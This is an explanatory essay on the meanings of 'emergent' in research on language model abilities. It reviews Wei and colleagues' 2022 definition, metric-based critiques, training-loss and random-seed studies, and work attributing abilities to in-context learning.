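# What "emergent" means in claims about the emergent abilities of language models

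## What "emergent" meant in Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of earlier results, proposed the most cited definition of an emergent ability in language model research: an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The word "emergent" already had a long history in physics and biology, and it brought other meanings with it. People who call an ability emergent often mean that it appeared suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it, that it is new in kind, or that nobody trained the model for it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. Much of the dispute over emergent abilities comes from confusing them.

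### Basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. It writes by picking likely words one after another. In a stage called pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next word. *Scale* means the size of a model and its training. Researchers measure it in parameters, in the amount of training text, or in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The largest version of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train.

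A *scaling law* is a curve that relates a model's prediction error on text to its scale. Researchers fit the curve to results from small models and use it to estimate a bigger model's error before paying to train it. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. But they describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and nobody can tell from the curve alone whether the bigger model will be able to add numbers.

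Researchers test a language model with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions, and a *metric*, the rule for turning the model's answers into a score. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a model with that score is at chance level. Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues discuss use *few-shot prompting*, in which the tester writes a few worked examples into the model's input, adds a new question of the same kind and lets the model continue the text, without changing its parameters.

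In logic, *equivocation* means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, a driver sees a sign reading "Fine for parking here" and concludes that parking there is fine. This mistake is easy to catch because the two meanings of "fine" are unrelated. Equivocation on "emergent" is much harder to notice because the word's meanings are closely related and often apply to the same ability.

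### From Anderson's essay to a definition for language models

Wei and colleagues gave a general definition of emergence as "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They adapted it from a January 2022 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who applied to AI an idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." Anderson argued that knowing the laws of elementary particles is not enough to work out the rest of science. Explaining how large collections of particles behave requires new concepts, and someone who understands every part might not be able to predict what the whole will do.

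Defining emergence as a qualitative change makes it hard to test for, because people can disagree about which changes are qualitative. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's co-authors, told TechTalks that the group wanted something more precise (*AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models*, 2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

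The narrower definition is clearer, but it changes the comparison. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, while Wei and colleagues compare a big model with a small one, and both are wholes. The definition also no longer requires a difference in kind. If an ability only has to be absent in the smaller thing and present in the larger, then carrying a piano is an emergent ability of vehicles, because a lorry can carry one that a van cannot. Yet in the paragraph right after their definition, Wei and colleagues call the rise in performance a "qualitative change", as if they still required a difference in kind.

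### Five meanings in one paper

The paper contains wording for at least five meanings of the word.

| Meaning | Claim about the ability | Wording in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-only | Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" |
| Sudden | Scores rise from chance level to well above it over a small range of scale | "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" |
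| Unpredictable | No stated method, applied to smaller models, reveals it before someone tests the larger model | "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems" |
| Qualitatively new | It differs in kind from what smaller models do, and is not merely better | "qualitative changes in behavior" |
| Untrained | The model has it although its developers did not train for it, or although nothing like it was in the training data | "not explicitly included in pre-training" |

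Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability only as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Their other claims about emergence appear in the surrounding sentences, some of them through the term "phase transition", which physicists use for changes like freezing and boiling. They explain the term as a dramatic change in behavior that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems. That explanation combines the claims that the change is abrupt, that it is a change in kind, and that it is unpredictable, but a change can have some of these properties without the others. Water turns to steam abruptly, and steam is different in kind from water, yet cooks know the boiling temperature beforehand. A gradual change can also be unforeseen, as when a reservoir silts up by a centimetre a year and surprises a town that never measured its depth.

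The paper includes examples that fit one meaning of "emergent" but not the other. Its list of emergent abilities includes eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", for which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. The technique helps only models above about 40 million parameters, so the ability is larger-only, but it is not untrained, because the researchers trained the models for exactly this. Wei and colleagues also mention cases where GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model, set new records on question-answering and arithmetic tests with few-shot prompting alone, without any training aimed at those tests. Because the scores followed smooth, predictable curves, Wei and colleagues say that these abilities are "not necessarily emergent".

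"Untrained" needs more care than the other terms because the word "explicitly" makes it ambiguous. The claim may mean that the developers did not aim to teach the task, or that the training data contained no examples of it, which is far harder to establish. Hardly any few-shot task is explicitly part of pre-training, since developers train the model only to predict the next word, but the training text may still contain examples of the task. A web page of solved addition problems trains a model to add, whether or not the developers knew the page was there.

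### Whether unpredictability follows from the definition

In the abstract, Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is present in larger models but not in smaller ones. They conclude from this definition that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." They introduce this conclusion with "thus" in the abstract and introduction, and with "hence" in the discussion.

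An invented example shows that the step fails. Take a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, and suppose everyone agrees that a model has the ability in question once it scores 60%. A model with 1 billion parameters scores 30%, one with 10 billion scores 40% and one with 100 billion scores 50%. Every tenfold increase adds ten points, so for a model with *N* parameters

score = 30 + 10 × log₁₀(*N* / 1 billion).

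The formula gives a score of 60% at a trillion parameters, and when someone trains that model, it scores 60%. The ability is emergent by the stated definition because all the smaller models lacked it and the larger one has it, even though simple extrapolation predicted the score exactly.

Wei and colleagues could naturally reply that this is not what they mean by "not present". For few-shot tasks, they say that performance must be random until a certain scale. If the three smaller models had all scored 25%, which is chance level, extending the line would give 25% at every larger scale, and the prediction would fail. This reply repairs the argument only by adding the premise that performance stays flat at chance level before it rises. That premise is half of what "sudden" means, but it is not part of the larger-only definition.

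Even the repaired argument shows only that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extending the curve of scores on the same task. A child who cannot reach the top shelf at four, five or six also has a flat record, but a parent who plots the child's height can predict the year the child will reach it. Whether language models have a similarly predictive measure is an empirical question. Wei and colleagues tried one candidate, the model's prediction error on the correct answers, and could not use it to predict the threshold. Their failure is evidence that the abilities were hard to predict in 2022, but the definition of emergence adds nothing to that evidence. The abstract describes emergent abilities as "an unpredictable phenomenon" without qualification, which is a much stronger claim than one or two failed methods can support.

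The discussion section then gives "unpredictable" a further meaning. Wei and colleagues write that few-shot tasks are "also unpredictable in the sense that" pre-training does not explicitly include them. But an ability can be predictable even if it was never explicitly trained. A language teacher would expect someone who has learned Spanish to read a fair amount of Portuguese without lessons. Wei and colleagues also remark that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do, which is true and important, but is about how few tasks people have tested.

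### The evidence in the paper

The best evidence of suddenness comes from arithmetic. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, has a test made up of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then performance jumps at 13 billion parameters, or 2 × 10²² FLOPs. In a blog post the following year, Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, placed the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. That is less than a doubling, a small range by any standard in this field. (Whether the jump survives a change of metric is a separate matter, which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo took up in 2023.)

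The scale at which arithmetic emerges depends on the task and the series of models. LaMDA, another Google model, stays near zero on the same test until it reaches 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs, about five times the compute that GPT-3 needed. For addition and subtraction with four or five digits, GPT-3 needed its full 175 billion parameters.

The Word in Context benchmark is more relevant to prediction. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing earns 50%. With one worked example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla did better than that, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was responsible, and suggested building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions instead of only left to right. Google later scaled PaLM, which has the same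 left-to-right design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the largest version scored above chance.

GPT-3's developers were well informed, but they saw a flat performance curve and guessed wrong about what would raise it, so it is fair to call the result a surprise. It is weaker evidence that the result was unforeseeable, because the developers were offering an explanation and had not applied any forecasting method that then failed. It is weaker still as evidence of suddenness, because the two PaLM models differ almost ninefold in size, and a 200-billion-parameter PaLM might have scored between them.

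Wei and colleagues themselves report the result that fits their definition least well. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion perform near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion performs above it. PaLM 62B also used less training compute than either. If "smaller" and "larger" in the definition refer to all language models, these 14 abilities are present in a smaller model and absent in two larger ones, which is the opposite of what the definition requires.

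Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data than LaMDA, with more code and more languages, and they point to architectural differences, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these explanations one by one, because retraining models of this size for each difference would cost too much. The paper describes other similar cases. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group then got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

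The definition supports only a relative claim that, within one series of models sharing a design and training recipe, the small ones fail at a task and the big ones succeed. That can be true and worth knowing, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. But the claim needs to specify the series and a minimum model size. The linguist Tal Linzen suggested stating a minimum, and Wei later conceded that the definition holds trivially for most tasks if small enough models count, since a model with one or two parameters will answer at random.

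### What people have meant by the word since

Two years after the paper, Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, counted at least four definitions in current research:

- a property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that property;
- a property that the model learned from its pre-training data;
- a property that larger models have and smaller ones lack, as in Wei and colleagues' definition;
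- a larger-only property that also appears sharply and at an unforeseeable scale, which is how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe the claim they set out to test.

The first two definitions are close to opposites, so two researchers can agree that a model has emergent properties and disagree about where those properties came from. Rogers and Luccioni think that properties learned from the data should be called learned. They also doubt the definition of emergent properties as those found only in larger models, because smaller models can sometimes do the task. The PaLM result raises much the same doubt. Another definition requires both that the change be sharp and that the scale at which it happens be unforeseeable, but the boiling water example shows that a sharp change can be predictable.

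Rogers and Luccioni then split the remaining definition, about explicit training, into two cases. Either the model saw no training data for the property, or it did and the developers didn't know. In their chess example, ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking but often illegal moves, and the web is full of chess transcripts. If this ability counts as emergent just because the developers didn't know about the data, then emergence depends partly on what developers know, and the ability would stop being emergent once somebody searched the data. The claim that there was no relevant data is much stronger, and they know of no evidence for it.

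Wei's definition has nonetheless become the standard one to quote. In their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti and colleagues (2025) call it the most used definition in academic work, though they note that the field has no consensus. But most of the roughly 100 papers in that survey equate emergence with discontinuous appearance, according to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Researchers seem to be using "emergent" to mean sudden while citing a definition that does not mention suddenness.

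Writers for a general audience mostly mean the same jump. Quanta Magazine described an emergent ability as undergoing "a sudden, unpredictable jump", and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also combines suddenness and unpredictability. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, instead combines a claim about forecasts with a claim about training, writing of capabilities that often appear to emerge "unexpectedly without explicit training".

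In lecture slides, Rogers (2025) reports a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing. Most of them took "emergence" to mean roughly generalization, a model's success on cases beyond those it learned from. Most also said they did not believe language models have emergent properties. This fits a July 2024 post in which Rogers reports that the most common sense in her polls was properties without support in the training data. She also considers this the sense with the least evidence behind it.

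The sample may lean toward doubters. Rogers (2023) began a talk in Copenhagen, *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, by polling the audience online. If many of the 220 answers came from such talks, they came from people who had chosen to hear a skeptic. The survey's two results also have to be read together, because someone who takes "emergent" to mean "without support in the training data", and denies that models have such properties, can still accept every curve in Wei and colleagues' paper. The majority's disbelief is therefore not a judgment about whether larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot.

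## Whether the jumps are sudden, as tested by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo

A year after Wei and colleagues' paper, the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they question whether language models have emergent abilities, which they define as "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs" on particular tasks as the models grow.

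Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not examine whether an ability is new in kind or whether the training data contained examples of it, and they do not deny that big models can do things that small ones almost never manage. Someone who uses "emergent" in Wei and colleagues' stated sense and cites the "mirage" paper as proof that emergent abilities are not real is switching between two senses of the word.

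### How steady progress can look like a jump

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In the answer to a sum, each digit can be a token. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the answer is *L* tokens long. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one digit makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Then

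chance that the whole answer is right = *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*).

Schaeffer and colleagues connect *p* to scale through a scaling law. The model's prediction error on a token is −ln *p*. They assume, for illustration, that this error falls as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. It follows that *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which climbs smoothly toward 1 as *N* grows. A test that accepts only perfect answers raises this smooth curve to the power *L*. For a five-token answer the two scores look like this:

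| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while accuracy stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this contrast. A model with *p* = 0.25 answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

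Both columns describe the same answers from the same models. The rise in accuracy is real, and anyone who needs correct sums will notice it, but it doesn't imply that something inside the model changed abruptly.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote. They keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. But the assumption can greatly change the predicted accuracy. If a model gets half of all sums entirely right and every digit of the rest wrong, *p* is 0.5 and its accuracy is 50%, but the formula gives 3%.

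A bigger worry is that *p* itself may not rise smoothly. Scaling laws cannot settle this, because sums are a tiny part of the text, so the average error could fall smoothly even if *p* for sums jumped. The formula shows that accuracy can jump without a jump in *p*, but only experiments can show whether *p* jumped.

### Multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring, such as exact matching on long answers, could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that prediction error fell even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation" for emergence, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

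Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model scores 1 on Multiple Choice Grade if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from the truth. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. Suppose four models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, while their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

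This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole test. If the questions vary in difficulty, models will cross the threshold on different questions at different sizes, and the average grade will rise gradually. For the average to jump, models have to cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

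Schaeffer and colleagues first had GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

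They also generated more test questions and went back to exact matching. On the larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Whether the small models lacked the ability, as the larger-only definition requires, depends on what "not present" means. They had it, very faintly, if the phrase means no better than guessing, but lacked it if the phrase means too unreliable to be useful.

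The weak point is that OpenAI offered only four sizes of model at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The arithmetic spike that Wei places between 7 and 13 billion falls inside the 26-fold gap between the two largest. Results from four models can show that the small models were making progress before their accuracy rose, but not whether the number of wrong digits fell steadily or abruptly within that gap.

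### The BIG-Bench evidence

Most other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. If five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a task, the emergence score is 4. If they score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50, it is 40, because most of the rise comes in one step.

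At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities hand-labelled by Wei, two metrics, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. King (2024), writing up a reading group's discussion of the paper, could not tell what cutoff separated a "possible" emergent ability from the rest. The group also noticed that accuracy, which the paper elsewhere treats as prone to jumps, showed no emergence in this analysis.

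The 92% means little without knowing how common the two metrics are. If nine drivers in ten are right-handed, about nine accidents in ten will involve right-handed drivers even if handedness has no effect on accidents. The nearest available base rate comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that other researchers selected from the full suite. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks that did not use multiple choice or exact match. Systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard* lists 85 tasks before that step and 78 after it, so 92% of those tasks also used one of the two metrics.

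Those 85 tasks are not a random sample, since earlier steps removed tasks with few examples or no human scores for comparison. A task that allows exact matching may also have other metrics. Still, the comparison suggests that the two metrics may dominate the list of emergent abilities simply because they dominate the benchmark. The count of 5 in 39 has a similar problem because it gives a metric used throughout the suite the same weight as specialized ones like "gender minority stereotype score".

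Scoring the same task in two ways avoids the base-rate problem. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for tasks on which the LaMDA models jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. For example, two models might have learned nothing about the questions on a test with four options, each correct equally often. If one always puts all its probability on option A, its average Brier score is 1.5 (in the version that sums over the options). If the other always gives each option 25%, it gets a better score, 0.75.

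Du and colleagues compared the LaMDA results with the Brier score for random guessing and found that only the largest model beat it. Their interpretation depends on a guess about how the 2023 paper normalized its scores. If the guess is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with enough combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. Even 88,000 is too high, because it assumes that every metric is applied to every task. The warning still holds with smaller numbers. If one combination in a thousand showed a jump by chance, 88,000 combinations would produce 88 false discoveries, and using only three metrics per task would still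 produce six or seven.

### Jumps made on purpose

If metrics can create jumps, it should be possible to produce one where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image networks. They trained autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and found that the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single images, but their ability appeared suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly.

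These experiments prove that a metric can produce an apparent jump, but they do not show that metrics produced the jumps reported in language models.

In the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in it should be taken to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. The spring preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", which they softened to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published version. In May, Stanford HAI's own news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), turned the title's question into a statement.

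### Which score matters

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add.

This is a good defence of accuracy as a measure of usefulness, but it does not refute the 2023 paper's main argument. Accuracy is the right measure for a user who needs correct sums, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model changed abruptly inside needs a measure without a built-in threshold.

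Wei's other objection, that some jumps remain under softer metrics, is more damaging. Wei points to a large kink in the prediction error itself on a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same scale as the strict ones.

Wei also had not seen substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict when the strict ones would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. A smooth curve found after testing the large model weakens the claim that the jump was sudden, but it does not show that the jump could have been forecast before the test.

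### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text, rather than in model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly on 12 benchmarks during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, so a smaller model could match a larger one if it was trained for longer.

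On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues also checked continuous metrics on the two exam benchmarks. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold, and the Brier score did not beat random guessing until the loss fell below that threshold.

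This is evidence against the view that continuous metrics always remove the threshold. It is weaker evidence of suddenness, because they say performance "gradually climbs" afterwards. A flat stretch followed by a gradual climb is enough to make simple extrapolation fail, but it is not a jump. They also did not report continuous metrics for the word problems, where a long chain of steps makes the *p*ᴸ explanation most plausible. The value of 2.2 applies only to their mix of training text and their tokenizer.

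### Training the same model again

Most scaling curves show one trained model at each size. But training involves chance, because a *random seed* determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

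With the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly with model size for some random seeds and followed a nearly straight line for others. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size.

An invented example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is about a 57% chance that the models will fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one, even though the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points at each step.

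The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the prediction error on the worst token in each answer, so strict scoring did not create them. They did find one abrupt change, when successful runs first appeared at three layers of depth or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

They found similar groups of training runs in a language model with 500 million parameters, after resetting part of it and training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. One group scored near 0% on four-option questions and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so the low group had failed to learn the answer format, and much of what "emerged" was giving a valid answer. Nobody has run hundreds of seeds on the largest models, so it is unknown how much of their results is due to the random seed.

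Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models during training instead of comparing them only after it ended. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers with a single token. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The metric cannot explain this jump, because probability is continuous and errors cannot compound across tokens when the answer is only one token long.

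The timing varied by seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention patterns, which control the earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that learning the patterns caused the jump, at least for simple tasks in models far smaller than GPT-3.

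Sudden learning of this kind is compatible with smooth scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language modelling consists of many separate small skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. If a model learns each of thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average prediction error can still fall smoothly. A task that depends on only a few of those skills can nevertheless go from failure to success in a short stretch of training.

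## Whether the abilities are new or untrained, as tested by Lu and colleagues

In April 2023, the American news program *60 Minutes* reported that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. Its example, in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" to prompts in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know." James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that with very little prompting the program could now "translate all of Bengali." The correspondent, Scott Pelley, called such skills "emergent properties."

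The program was PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of PaLM's training data. The training data ran to 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Google replied that it had never denied this. It had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them.

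Three claims are mixed up here: that the developers did not aim at the ability, that the training data held nothing like it, and that it is different in kind from what models did before. Of these, only the claim about the data fails, even in the narrower form that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave in 2022, when he said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used automatic tools to search the training data and found 43,046 Bengali–English translation pairs. The tools make mistakes, but nearly all of those pairs would have to be mistakes for Pichai to be right.

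The claim about the developers' aims still holds, since nobody at Google had put the translations in the training data on purpose. Nobody tested whether translating Bengali differs in kind from translating other languages, and it is hard to see why it would for a model that already translated dozens of them.

Briakou and colleagues also illustrate what the "very little prompting" did. When they asked PaLM to translate from English into Bengali and named the languages in English, only about two thirds of the output was in Bengali. When they wrote "Bengali" in Bengali instead, 99.5% was. One word cannot teach a model a language, so PaLM must have already learned Bengali.

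It is easy to confuse the claim that a task was absent from the training data with the claim that developers didn't train the model to do it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a summary of the 2022 paper written by members of that paper's team, refers to tasks "not explicitly included in their training data." The next sentence gives GPT-3's two-digit multiplication as an example, because developers had not explicitly trained it to multiply. That doesn't show whether the data included multiplication.

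### What Lu and colleagues took away

Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath asked how many emergent abilities remain when a model gets no help with the task. They released their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024.

*In-context learning* is the improvement a model gets from the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. For example, in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) showed a Llama 3 model that 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asked for 8 + 3. The model answered 12, so it had picked up the rule "add, then add one more" from two examples.

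Lu and colleagues removed the examples by using *zero-shot* prompts, which contain only the question. But many models have had *instruction tuning*, in which developers train them further on a range of tasks phrased as instructions with correct answers. Lu and colleagues suspected that instructions help a tuned model in the same way that examples help an untuned one. So their strictest test used zero-shot prompts with *base models*, which have had only pre-training.

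A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Are emergent abilities in large language models*, gives the numbers from the 2023 version. Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had called 14 of the tasks emergent. Instruction-tuned models with examples in the prompt still showed the emergent pattern, but in the strictest test it remained on only 2 of the 14. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, explains what the models can do, and that there is no evidence of emergent reasoning.

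Failure in the strictest test, the zero-shot one, can mean that a model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt did not bring it out. A base model continues text, and a bare question has many plausible continuations besides an answer, such as another question. Lu and colleagues scored answers flexibly, so a right answer in different words could count, but this does not help if the model doesn't produce an answer. Similarly, when judged by the prompt that named the languages in English, PaLM looked much worse at writing Bengali than it was.

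Lu and colleagues also argue that base models prompted with examples and instruction-tuned models prompted without them succeed at largely the same tasks, which suggests a shared mechanism. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, followed this up by instruction-tuning 90 models. They found that the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the scores their base models got when prompted with examples. They infer that pre-training data limits tuned models just as it limits base models.

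The correlation is good evidence that instruction tuning builds on what a model already has, but weaker evidence of a shared limit. Children's heights at five and at fifteen are also correlated, even though all of the children have grown. Bigoulaeva and colleagues think that models extrapolate from their training data rather than merely recall it, which leaves open how far models can extrapolate.

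### Does in-context learning rule out emergence?

An ability that depends on in-context learning can still be emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it. Most of their examples were few-shot tasks. According to Bonial and colleagues, Lu and colleagues' explanation is that in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until, at some critical point, a model can solve a given task. That is a proposed cause of abilities found only in larger models, so it is hardly a reason to deny that they exist.

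It also does not show that an ability is untrained in either sense. Nobody designed GPT-3's training to produce in-context learning. Rogers and Luccioni quote a 2021 report that called GPT-3's few-shot performance an emergent property because it was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise." So researchers have used in-context learning both as a leading example of emergence and to explain why other abilities are not emergent. Lu and colleagues varied the prompts and the tuning, which cannot reveal what was in the models' pre-training data.

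One of Lu's co-authors, replying to readers of the LessWrong summary, argued that in-context learning is not emergent because it improves predictably with scale. But someone can predict that in-context learning will improve without being able to predict which tasks it will let models solve, or at what model size. GPT-3's developers knew a great deal about few-shot prompting and still guessed wrong about the Word in Context test. The co-author also wrote that solvable tasks are not really emergent, and that this "will remain the case for any new tasks" that models turn out to solve. If so, no future ability could count against the view, so it is no longer a prediction.

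The finding matters most for the claim that large models have a new kind of ability, general reasoning that works without help. Lu and colleagues found little sign of that in the models they tested. But "in-context learning" describes how the tester presented the task, not what the model computed, and many people would call working out a rule from two examples a kind of reasoning. Bonial and colleagues disagree, because the person who chose the examples has already found the pattern. Their objection is fair for examples written to teach a rule, but it is weaker when the model must apply the rule to a hard case that the person could not have solved.

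### The Bath announcement

In August 2024 the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) presented the study to the press. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Without examples or instruction tuning, the models failed at most of the supposedly emergent tasks.
2. So their abilities come from in-context learning, memory and skill with language.
3. So they cannot master new skills without explicit instruction.
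4. So they are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe."
5. So they pose no existential threat.

The claim that models *cannot* master new skills goes further than the experiments, which tested particular models and found no evidence of certain abilities. Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that the models are controllable, predictable and safe. Someone who tells an AI system to raise a company's profits has given an explicit instruction without choosing the methods. Knowing that a model needs instructions is also not enough to predict which ones it will be able to carry out. And if a dangerous ability needs a prompt, anyone who can write the prompt can use it.

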